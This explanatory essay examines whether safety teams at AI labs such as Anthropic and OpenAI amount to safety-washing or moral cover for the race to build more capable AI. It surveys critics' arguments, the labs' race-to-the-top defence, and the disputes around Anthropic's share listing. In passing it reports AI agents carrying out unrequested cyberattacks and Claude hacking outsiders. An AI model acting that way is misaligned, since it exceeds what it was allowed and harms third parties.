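# Safety-washing and moral cover: do safety teams inside AI labs legitimise the race?

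## What safety-washing and moral cover mean

Safety-washing means making a product, practice or company seem safer, or more concerned with safety, than it is. Moral cover is the legitimacy that safety work, however sincere and useful, lends to the rest of what a company does. Critics bring both charges against the companies that build the most capable AI systems. These companies warn that AI could do enormous harm and pay staff to prevent it, but still compete to build stronger AI. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, published in November 2026 as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, contrasts the company's "safety" branding with its attempt to build AI that improves itself.

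### AI labs and their safety work

An AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The word "lab" is a little misleading because it suggests a research institute, while these are businesses with profit motives and close ties to some of the richest corporations in the world. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the news outlet Transformer, DeepMind and OpenAI began turning research into products around 2022 and restricted what their staff could publish.

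Money is the plainest reason for AI companies to race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described a handful of companies competing outright for market share and investors' cash. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, partly agrees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" that makes AI's risks worse. He also argued for building anyway on strategic grounds, because abstaining may leave the technology to authoritarian powers. He was gloomier in an earlier essay, from January 2026, where he argued, in Quartz's summary, that the prize is so large that nobody can trust anyone inside the race to slow it down.

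Anthropic's answer to this problem is the "race to the top", the theory that a leading company with good safety practices pushes its rivals to adopt them. Amodei says the aim is to make AI companies compete on safety. Karpf replies that Anthropic is currently winning the race whose dangers Amodei describes.

A safety team is a group of staff at an AI lab whose job is to study, test for or reduce the dangers of its models. Many outsiders find it odd that these people work inside the labs. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, observed in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* that two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, which were also the two biggest companies advancing what AI can do. One can defend the arrangement by comparing it to aviation, where the people who build aeroplanes also work to stop them crashing. But many people in the field think that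 nobody yet knows how to make very powerful AI safe, and that the best hope is delay. On that view, a safety team at a leading lab helps an organisation whose main business is the opposite of what safety requires.

One kind of public document that safety teams produce is the safety framework, which states which dangerous capabilities a lab tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) defines such policies as protocols for keeping the risks of the most advanced models at an acceptable level. Companies began publishing frameworks in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined afterwards, but METR counted only twelve that had published one. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine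 versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from v1.0 in September 2023 to v3.4.

Later in the process, a lab publishes a system card, which reports on the tests and risks of a particular model. This usually happens at general release, when the model becomes available to the public or to all customers rather than only to the lab's own staff or a few selected partners. A system card therefore contains claims about an existing model, unlike a framework's promises about future ones.

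### Where the word comes from

The term "safety-washing" derives from "greenwashing", itself a play on "whitewashing". According to NRDC's *What Is Greenwashing?*, the environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" in a 1986 essay, after visiting a hotel in Fiji that asked guests to reuse their towels for the planet's sake. Reusing towels also saved the hotel money, and the hotel was expanding near sensitive island ecosystems at the time.

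The technology world borrowed the suffix "-washing" in 2018, at first for ethics. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credited "ethics-washing" to Chris Marsden, who had used it at a conference in Cambridge that May. Wagner complained that companies and governments were treating ethics as a soft alternative to law. The essay gives the example of a member of DeepMind's ethics team who, on a conference panel, stressed how ethically the company behaved but blamed the British government for DeepMind receiving the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis. Wagner did not want to abandon ethics, and proposed six minimum criteria for taking an ethical programme seriously, including independent outside oversight, openness about the reasons for decisions, and a clear statement of what happens when the programme's commitments conflict with the law.

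A year later the philosopher Thomas Metzinger applied the phrase to the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI, which he had helped draft as a member of a 52-person expert group. His article *Ethics washing made in Europe* called the guidelines a case of ethical white-washing and also the best text in the world on their subject. The two judgements are compatible because, as AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* explains, he was referring to companies that keep an ethical debate going in order to postpone or prevent legislation, and good guidelines can serve that purpose as well as bad ones. Others use the term more narrowly. In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, Harcourt (2026) uses it to mean appearing to take a worry seriously and then dismissing it with a "meaningless kitemark" (a kitemark is a British seal of product quality). Bietti's *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) names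 the opposite mistake in its title, where critics dismiss ethical work wholesale because companies have misused it.

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) examined 424 articles on OpenAI's website from December 2015 to July 2025 and found some form of the word "ethics" in only 16. In 2024 alone, it counted 687 uses of "safe" or "safety" and 7 of "ethics". These counts indicate which vocabulary the company prefers but don't measure whether it means what it says. They do suggest why a critic of AI labs would now use the term "safety-washing" first.

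The best-known account of safety-washing is *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), posted on the web forum LessWrong in July 2022. It begins with a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California that belongs to the oil company Chevron. According to Scholl, Chevron spends little on maintaining the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. Scholl took the figures from a book hostile to the company and had confirmed only that the preserve and the advertisements exist. The second example is hotel signs asking guests to reuse towels, whose net effect on the environment Scholl guessed to be mildly positive. The third is a new AI company that planned to train models to operate every software interface in the world and described this as the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl suspected the project would do harm, but admitted to knowing nothing about it beyond the company's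 website.

Scholl proposed "safetywashing" as a new term, arguing that people avoid something more easily once it has a name. But a commenter on *Safetywashing* recalled hearing the term a lot while working on AI ethics in 2018, mostly, they thought, on Twitter and perhaps Slack. Scholl seems to have reinvented the term and brought it to a wider audience.

Something similar happened again six months later. Vaintrob (2023), in *Beware safety-washing*, drafted a more detailed account before noticing that Scholl's existed. Vaintrob defined the practice as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe, or that safety is a big priority for a company, when it is not. The post lists ways of doing it. A company might pick whichever approach to safety suits it, or say "safety" when it means that its model is polite and unbiased. It might also build a safety team, feature the team in the media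 and give it little power. *Beware safety-washing* then names four harms:

- People lose track of what matters, because the terms stop meaning anything.
- People work for or fund harmful projects that they take to be good ones.
- A false sense of progress leads others to prepare less.
- Companies that can get the credit without the work have less reason to do the work.

Safety-washing can be confused with "AI washing" (covered in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, 2026), which means exaggerating how much AI a product contains and has little to do with danger. The word's use in research can also cause confusion. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ask whether benchmarks for AI safety measure progress in safety at all.

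### How the two charges differ

Safety-washing requires a false impression. Volkswagen's "clean diesel" campaign is a crude environmental example. According to NRDC, the cars carried software to cheat emissions tests and produced up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Eight American state attorneys general made a similar allegation against OpenAI in October 2026, when they sued it over what it had told consumers about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children. Under the legal theory that Neely (2026) highlights in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, the wrong is making misleading statements about the model, whether or not the model is dangerous. No court has yet tested the allegations.

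It is harder to prove that a company has given a false impression about AI safety than about car emissions, because an inspector can measure exhaust. A commenter on *Beware safety-washing* objected that nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so an outsider can seldom show objectively that a company is doing it wrong. This is a fair point about broad claims such as "we put safety first", but it applies less to narrow ones, such as a lab's claim that it ran, before launch, the tests its framework promised.

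Moral cover does not require a false impression. NRDC counts it as greenwashing when companies promote a legitimate environmental project to draw attention away from the rest of their business. Metzinger's complaint about the European guidelines was of this kind, and so is much of what people have called ethics-washing. Daily Nous' *When There’s no Fun in Funding* uses that term for the co-opting of ethicists by commercial interests, which can happen to a scrupulous ethicist as easily as to a careless one. "Greenwashing" and "ethics-washing" do not distinguish between creating a false impression and providing moral cover. This has caused problems, because a lab can rebut the first charge ("everything we published is true, and the research is good") without answering the second.

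Scholl's start-up illustrates safety-washing without moral cover. If Scholl was right about it, the company had given a false impression of its product, but it had no body of real safety work that could improve the reputation of its other activities. An arrangement that Anthropic announced in October 2026 could produce the reverse, moral cover without safety-washing. Neely reports that six METR staff now have company hardware, office space and internal tools, and that METR will publish its own risk assessments, which Anthropic cannot veto. Anthropic can require redactions only within categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. If all of this works as described and does some good, an investor could read the terms, including those on redactions, believe nothing false, and still feel easier about funding a company that is racing to build more powerful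 AI. That would be moral cover, though this example doesn't show that any investor has reacted this way.

The two charges can be told apart by asking how the audience would react if it knew everything about the lab's safety work. If it would lose confidence, the charge is safety-washing. If it would stay confident, and that confidence would still make the lab's riskier projects easier to pursue, the charge is moral cover. Disclosure and outside audits therefore work against safety-washing but do little against moral cover, and may even add to it, since an audited safety programme is more impressive than an unaudited one.

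Neither charge depends on bad intent. Scholl thought that people who earnestly care had put up some of the towel signs, and the start-up's founders may well have believed their own slogan. Andreas Rasche, a business professor, told NRDC that he often sees well-meant environmental programmes fall short because of mismanagement and poor internal communication. In AI, there is decent evidence that lab leaders are sincerely worried. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that they gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote, and that AI experts with no tie to the big companies are just as concerned. This counts heavily against the theory that the warnings are a marketing trick. But a sincere safety team can still provide moral cover, and if anything its sincerity makes that cover more persuasive.

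### From safety work to speed

The word "cover" implies that safety teams kept somebody from objecting who otherwise would have. This is a causal claim with four steps.

1. A lab does safety work that outsiders can see.
2. The work reassures an audience.
3. That audience's resistance falls.
4. The lab moves faster than it otherwise would have.

*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that looking serious about safety helps labs recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and market to consumers. Investors are a fourth audience. Researchers can resist by turning down jobs, investors by holding back money, customers by buying elsewhere and lawmakers by writing rules. Wagner and Metzinger described how this appearance of seriousness works on lawmakers before anyone applied the idea to the race between labs. Some people would also count the lab itself as an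 audience because of risk compensation, in which its leaders take more risk when they are, or feel, better protected.

Any of the four steps can fail. The public may ignore system cards, and the customers who are reassured might have bought anyway. Visible safety work can even increase resistance, because it gives opponents a standard to hold the company to. The attorneys general built their case on OpenAI's own statements, and Brinsa (2026) argues in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that a US Federal Trade Commission investigation could use labs' voluntary safety statements the same way. The race to the top starts with the same first step, but then rivals see the safety work and copy it. Even if all four steps hold, the safety work might prevent more harm than the extra speed causes.

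The fourth step uses a distinction between binding and descriptive rules. A rule is binding if it makes a release later, narrower or different from what it would have been without the rule. A rule or report is descriptive if it records a release decision without changing it. Suppose a lab plans to launch a model on 1 March, and its framework requires a test of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the result delays the launch to April or limits the model to vetted customers, the rule is binding. If the lab runs the test, publishes the result in a system card and launches on 1 March as planned, the rule looks descriptive. But it may still have been binding, for example if engineers added a safeguard in January because they knew the test was coming. Nobody can directly observe what would have happened without the rule, and a lab's staff can judge it far better than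 outsiders can.

Release timing is nevertheless the most direct test available. Critics say safety work helps labs move faster, and a binding rule would most obviously delay releases, so both sides' theories can be checked against the same dates. The labs' own spokesmen accept this test. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. Launch dates are also public and, unlike statements of values, hard to misrepresent.

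A launch can slip because computing power is short or the product is unfinished, and the company has an incentive to describe the delay as caution. A lab can also use a model internally for months before general release, so a delayed release does not mean the lab has slowed down.

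## The critics' case: safety teams make the race easier to run

Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, wrote *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*. Ellen's case against taking safety jobs at AI labs comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Safety work inside a lab raises the safety that people perceive by more than it raises actual safety.
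2. People resist a lab less when they perceive it as safer.
3. So the work does net harm.

### Perceived safety and actual safety

Ellen supports the first premise by comparing AI with older industries. The makers of a machine usually decide what it is for, where it will run and who will use it, then make it safe for that use. AI labs want their models to do almost anything for almost anyone. Ellen thinks this leaves safety staff without a fixed product to make safe, while their colleagues keep expanding the product. He calls such jobs "close-to-ceremonial". The company can still advertise the work, which Ellen thinks helps it fend off stricter rules, such as a duty to document the copyrighted material in its training data.

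Ellen took this complaint to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and runs a job board, in a private letter. He objected that the board listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety, including some for product managers or IT support. 80,000 Hours removed one software engineering job. Ellen published the letter nine months after sending it, and the readers who replied mostly disputed the first premise.

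One commenter asked whether Ellen would really prefer that nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind worked on safety. Ellen said it depended on the work. He would welcome staff who narrowed what the models were for, but he would rather the labs left the ceremonial jobs empty and admitted they were being reckless. Another commenter agreed that a researcher with good alternatives should avoid a ceremonial job, but thought it far from obvious that lab safety research was ceremonial. This commenter argued that even a ceremonial job could be worth taking. Insiders learn what the labs are doing, and engineers who eat lunch with a worried colleague every day may start to worry too. Employees can also blow the whistle, which outsiders can't, and they will already be in place if the company's politics change.

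Ellen called whistleblowing the crux. He would have some hope that the presence of safety staff did more good than harm if some of them were willing to blow the whistle, but he had seen little sign of this and asked when they would start, if not now.

I would not call this a refutation of the first premise, and the replies do not show a safety team removing any particular danger. 

Most of them are about what insiders might do later. But Ellen gives no measurements either, and the premise compares two quantities that nobody has measured on the same scale.

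The critics' argument also requires that safety teams add more risk by helping projects go ahead than they remove by making them safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. A safety team cuts this to 8%, and lawmakers who would have blocked the project let it through because the team's work impresses them. The team has then increased the overall risk, even though it made the project safer, because the project would otherwise have been stopped. But if lawmakers would never have blocked the project, the team has cut the risk from 10% to 8%, however much they overrate its work.

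More generally, let *r* be the share of the danger that the team removes, and *q* the chance that somebody would have stopped the project if the team had not existed. If *R* is the original risk, the risk with the team is (1 − *r*)*R* and the risk without it is (1 − *q*)*R*. The team therefore does net harm when *q* is greater than *r*. A team that removes a fifth of the danger does net harm only if there was more than a one-in-five chance of somebody stopping the project without it. (This assumes that the team's work always wins permission, and that a stopped project is harmless, which it isn't if a less careful rival builds the same thing.)

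Ellen's conclusion follows easily from his estimate of *r*. He believes that nobody can control very general AI well enough to keep it safe, so he puts *r* close to zero, and even a slim chance of stopping the labs outweighs it. Someone who thinks safety research is making decent progress would need much better evidence about *q* to reach the same conclusion. The calculation also doesn't depend on the lawmakers being mistaken. If they would tolerate a 9% risk and correctly judged this one to be 8%, the project would still go ahead, which would be moral cover without safety-washing.

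The second premise sounds like common sense, and it is probably most plausible for recruitment. Mikhail Samin, who runs the AI Governance and Safety Institute, claims that dozens of the people making Anthropic's models more capable would refuse the same job at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. He says they think it is good for Anthropic to be at the frontier, and he thinks they are wrong. If his number is roughly right, Anthropic's reputation for safety has helped it recruit people for the race itself. Neither Ellen nor the commenters offered evidence on how other audiences react.

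### "Moderate accelerationists"

In 2025 Ellen made a more direct charge against the people who founded Anthropic. He argued that they had acted in effect as "moderate accelerationists" since their days at OpenAI, speeding up AI while giving safety as the reason. This charge doesn't depend on reassuring an audience, because here the safety-minded researchers do the accelerating themselves. Ellen cites these decisions, relying heavily on the journalist Karen Hao's book about OpenAI:

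- In 2017 Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei, Tom Brown and others published a method for training AI on human preferences. People compared pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour, and the system learned to do what they preferred. It worked on Atari games and simulated robots with human feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions. Ellen says the method later made language models fit to sell.
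- After GPT-2, Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up its language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately. He wanted to use all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, at a time when a few dozen chips counted as large-scale. Some colleagues preferred a more gradual approach.
- In January 2020 a group that included most of Anthropic's seven future founders published "scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to its size, its training data and the computing power spent on it. Ellen thinks this drew competitors' attention to the benefits of scaling.
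- Amodei's team then built GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), ten times more than any earlier model of its type.
- In 2021 the group left to start Anthropic, which moved from internal research to selling models.

Ellen rejects the defence that someone else would have done the same anyway. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind GPT, but its executives did not invest heavily until ChatGPT alarmed them. According to Hao, Chinese companies also waited for ChatGPT. Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and he credits Amodei's circle with removing most of the obstacles.

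The historical claim is better supported than the speculative one. Hao's reporting suggests that GPT-3 spurred other labs to act. Geoffrey Irving, a former research lead on OpenAI's safety side, took a memo in favour of scaling to DeepMind in 2019, and DeepMind put more resources into scaling because of GPT-3. But Ellen himself says that his account is not balanced and that many others at OpenAI also pushed for scaling, including Ilya Sutskever, who officially directed it. He also says any company in OpenAI's position would have trained its models to behave acceptably, because customers and governments would have demanded it. If so, the safety researchers' human feedback method added little safety, but it can't have sped up the race much either.

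The people who funded Anthropic's start face the same uncertainty. A commenter suggested to Jaan Tallinn, an early investor, that the company would have struggled to get started without money from him and Dustin Moskovitz. Tallinn was certain that it wouldn't have struggled. But he accepted that it was an open question whether the safety work he had funded made up for the rest, and complained about "sign uncertainty", meaning that one can't tell whether an action does more good than harm.

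### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a much broader coalition took up the complaint in the three-sentence *MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. They say the company uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, and that it has quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and call on people to reject its attempt to amass power.

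The organiser was the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. In its press release, it said only that it had "joined" the coalition, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in its newsletter, *AISN #86*, that it had led the effort. They counted more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November, up from the roughly 430 that Frank (2026) reported in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* on the evening of the listing.

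The signatories have little else in common. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and three leaders of the PauseAI movement want AI development to stop, while Guillaume Verdon, who founded the "e/acc" movement under the name Beff Jezos, wants it to go faster. Other signatories include the Nobel economist Oliver Hart, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and a former prime minister of Nepal. Geoffrey Irving also signed, as did Thomas Metzinger, who had accused companies of ethics washing seven years earlier. A few signatories run their own technology companies, so not all of them are disinterested.

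*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises three more specific charges that the Center for AI Safety made in support of the Statement: that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as a core advantage, that in February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The gap between warning and conduct is the strongest part of this criticism, since Anthropic openly warns about AI and builds it. "Quietly" is harder to defend, because Anthropic published its revised policy and argued for it. In a passage quoted by Futurism, the company said that a lone pause would let the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It is also hard to say that Anthropic hid the danger from investors. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), the prospectus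 warned of "catastrophic or existential risks" and gave no assurance that the company's safeguards would prove adequate. This disclosure weakens a charge of safety-washing on this point, but it doesn't weaken a charge of moral cover.

Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but the coalition singles out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as an AI safety company. That makes sense if the complaint is about moral cover, which the most trusted company is best placed to provide, but it doesn't show that Anthropic is the most dangerous lab. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that many researchers he knows believe it is the most dangerous, but this is one man's report of his acquaintances' views.

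In its public remarks around the listing, Anthropic restated its position but did not answer the charges individually. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had sought a race to the top and remained true to its vision. At the Nasdaq on 19 November, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe, and not to bend to business or political pressure. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that this might be difficult because safety decisions that hurt profits will now move the share price and give investors reason to push back. Employees also have a financial stake, with combined holdings that NPR put at an estimated $232 billion.

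### Three groups with different remedies

Critics who fear human extinction mostly want a halt. In *Anthropic delenda est*, Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI US, objects to anyone building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, without a scientific consensus on safety and the public's consent. Elmore also accuses Anthropic of "safety washing" because it has popularised the idea that superintelligence can be safe as long as Anthropic builds it. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters stood outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices and demanded a ban on self-improving AI. They included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company in September. Joe Rogero, who belongs to the same school, advises safety-minded people not to join the labs. These critics don't think better safety teams would solve the problem, because they don't believe any team can yet make superintelligence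 safe.

Other critics think that talk of distant catastrophe draws attention away from harms that AI is already doing. The British government faced this objection in November 2023, when it held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park with extreme risks from future models high on the agenda. In an open letter to the prime minister, more than 100 trade unions, charities and other signatories called the summit a missed opportunity and complained that it had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. Critics also described the summit as "safety washing", arguing that governments and companies could look responsible by worrying about future models while doing little about existing ones.

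Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, has since made a similar case against Anthropic. She says that since its first safety policy, the company has focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on current problems such as ordinary chatbot errors. When Anthropic changed that policy in 2026, she said it was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing. On this view, the remedy is to hold companies accountable for the products they already sell. But the line between present and future harm is not always sharp. Criminals have used Claude for fraud and to try to create malware, and Anthropic tests its models for dangerous capabilities in areas that include cybersecurity, as the company pointed out in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

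A third set of critics believes labs exaggerate the danger to win regulation that suits them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Donald Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending rules to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks, who wanted fewer state AI laws, held Anthropic largely responsible for a wave of them that he said was hurting start-ups.

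Amodei (2025) responded a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, defending speaking honestly about both risks and benefits. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports that he also stressed the company's support for start-ups. California's SB 53, an AI safety law that Anthropic had endorsed that September, gives him some support, because it puts its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which spares nearly all start-ups. But even a sincere company can prefer rules that it already meets and its competitors don't.

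### Where the critics contradict each other

These groups can sign the same three sentences partly because the wording is broad enough to fit their different views. "Self-serving regulation" could mean rules that Anthropic made too weak, as the Center for AI Safety alleges, or rules that burden its smaller competitors, as Sacks alleges. A company could do both by weakening the rules that would bind it and supporting those that would bind others. But evidence for one charge is not evidence for the other, and readers can't tell from a signature which charge the signatory believes.

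The critics disagree most deeply about whether the warnings are true. Elmore assumes that they are and that Anthropic ignores them, while Sacks assumes that they are inflated, which would make the warnings the problem rather than the speed of building. Critics who focus on present harms can agree with Sacks that talk of extinction is convenient for the labs, but they want more regulation and he wants less. They would also criticise Elmore, whose campaign keeps public attention on superintelligence.

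Ellen and Sacks assume that audiences react in opposite ways. Ellen argues that safety work makes people too relaxed to resist, whereas Sacks argues that safety talk frightens lawmakers into passing bad laws. Both could be right if people feared the technology but trusted the company, believing that AI is so dangerous that careful people had better build it. Elmore accuses Anthropic of spreading roughly this message. Lawmakers who accepted it might well regulate AI heavily and still let Anthropic continue.

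## The labs' case: safety can be something companies compete on

Dario Amodei defends Anthropic by pointing to how its safety work affects other labs, and therefore the danger from models Anthropic didn't build, while critics mostly ask what safety work does for the lab that pays for it.

### The mechanism

Amodei explained the race to the top most fully in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026. There Amodei described the hope that led to Anthropic's founding, which was that the total risk from AI would be lower than if the company didn't exist. His account runs roughly as follows:

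1. Anthropic develops a safety technique or adopts a responsible practice, and publishes it. Other companies can then use it.
2. The practice attracts talented people. Amodei says Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many joined because of some practice of this kind.
3. When a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic.
4. Once a few candidates have done this, rivals become much more interested in the practice, "almost without fail". Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.
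5. Rivals adopt the practice so that they stop losing out.

Anthropic also publishes detailed risk analyses, which Amodei expects to improve public oversight of the whole industry. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and thinks people underestimate it because it happens implicitly and in many places at once.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Amodei calls the practice "X" and doesn't say which rivals took an interest in it. Those rivals may also have been interested without adopting it. A rival that wants to win back candidates only has to match the part of the practice that candidates can see, which leaves room for safety-washing.

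Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, likes the recruiting dynamic but has a different worry about it in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Candidates who want a job at Anthropic need to fit its culture, so they may cite X because it is the right thing to cite. The other company would then get a false impression of how much X matters to recruits. Mowshowitz still thinks the effects are usually good.

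Amodei says that "race to the top" does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI, but some critics think Anthropic does this anyway. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers from the company's behaviour that it plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for safety research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month.

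Amodei admits "a real tension" in the theory: it works better for the leading company, which can pull the others upward harder, but being ahead "also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that it still works to some extent for a company that is behind. He says Anthropic has spent six years trying to manage this tension and has made many mistakes, but that its record vindicates the strategy overall.

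By September 2026, Amodei had decided that the strategy was not enough by itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that every leading lab give outside evaluators the access an employee would have, that labs in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access immediately, without waiting for other labs, as the theory would recommend. But Amodei also called on governments to require the same of its rivals, so he evidently didn't want to rely on job candidates to spread the practice.

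### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind justify their programmes

OpenAI made the case for pursuing safety as a leading AI developer three years before Anthropic was founded. Its 2018 charter said that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how the technology affected society, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI also promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious rival that came close to building human-level AI first.

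Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since put more weight on what the company calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of gradually stronger models so that society can adapt and the company can find problems while the stakes are still fairly low. If this argument is right, delaying a release is not an obvious gain for safety, because the public cannot learn from a model that has not been released.

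Google DeepMind has been more cautious about going first. In the February 2025 version of its safety framework, it called the safety of advanced AI a global public good and said that some precautions lose much of their value unless every relevant company takes them. It added that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did. This makes sense, because if five labs refuse to help with a biological weapon and a sixth agrees, the attacker will use the sixth. But Amodei's theory depends on some lab acting before its rivals, which a lab that waits for them can't do.

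### Calvin's nine criticisms

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and said it arguably made dangerous releases harder to prevent than they already were. Hashim found this especially damaging because Anthropic has long argued that leading on AI gives it influence in Washington, which it can use to push for adequate rules.

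Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft bill. He said it translated the company's existing proposals into legal language, left out some things Anthropic wanted, and needed changes to clarify the states' role (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, replied on 19 October that the company was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. He listed nine things that made him wonder what kind of company Anthropic was (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

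Four of them were about the size and speed of the business. Anthropic had set up a team to design its own chips, signed deals for $500 billion of computing power, reported that Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks, and spent heavily on computing to speed up AI research. Two were about its own rules. The third version of the RSP dropped the promises to slow down or stop unilaterally, and a new "frontier compliance framework" set no binding rules for using models inside the company.

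The other three were about what Anthropic told people. Besides the draft bill, Calvin cited a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed incidents of Claude hacking outsiders on misconfiguration rather than "misaligned goals". The company later walked the letter back. He also cited Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place", which it made after the White House brokered voluntary commitments by AI companies.

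Amodei answered on X on 21 October. According to Mowshowitz's summary, he called the four business decisions ordinary and pointed out that they came before his call to slow down. He defended the rule changes as necessary for flexibility. He conceded that the letter, the comment and the draft bill could have been handled better, and took responsibility for them.

The answer about timing addresses the suggestion that Anthropic called for restraint and then ignored its own advice. It does little to answer critics who object to the speed itself, because chips, computing power and automated research, however ordinary, are what a lab needs to race.

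Amodei moved further on the bill. In his November essay he wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and Mowshowitz strongly agreed. The change followed weeks of criticism from campaigners and journalists, who probably influenced it more than any competitor did.

### Amodei's nine costly choices

Amodei also listed nine things Anthropic had done in the past year that he said were good for safety and bad for business. He argued that they far outweighed Calvin's nine. The table sorts Amodei's nine by how they affected the release of Anthropic's own models.

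| Choice | Effect on Anthropic's models |
|---|---|
| Keeping its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June 2026 | Delayed general release by about four months |
| Strict safeguards against biological weapons | Made the models less useful to some biologists, without a known delay |
| Refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control | Reduced the number of customers |
| Its clash with the US Department of War over how the military could use Claude | Limited one customer's uses |
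| Supporting California's SB 53 and other state laws | None directly, though the laws put duties on all the large labs |
| Supporting export controls | None, because the controls are there to slow Chinese labs |
| Publishing the policy essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* | None |
| Publishing long system cards and risk reports | None directly |
| Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | None |

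Only the Mythos decision clearly held a model back. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, quotes Amodei's estimate that the decision "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The next three choices limited what Anthropic's models could be used for or made them harder to get. The other five may have been expensive or politically risky, but Anthropic could have made all of them without changing any release.

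Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial and doesn't think any of the nine was a nefarious scheme. But he thinks other legitimate considerations compelled Anthropic to act as it did in several cases, in ways the public can't easily see. Amodei has pointed out a weakness in the long reports. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes his admission in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

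The list is decent evidence that Anthropic will give up money for safety. A race to the top also requires rivals to copy these choices, and one item on the list suggests that some rivals instead compete by offering customers less safety. Constantin reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic's biological safeguards are strict enough for biologists to joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against the company.

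### Have safety practices spread between labs?

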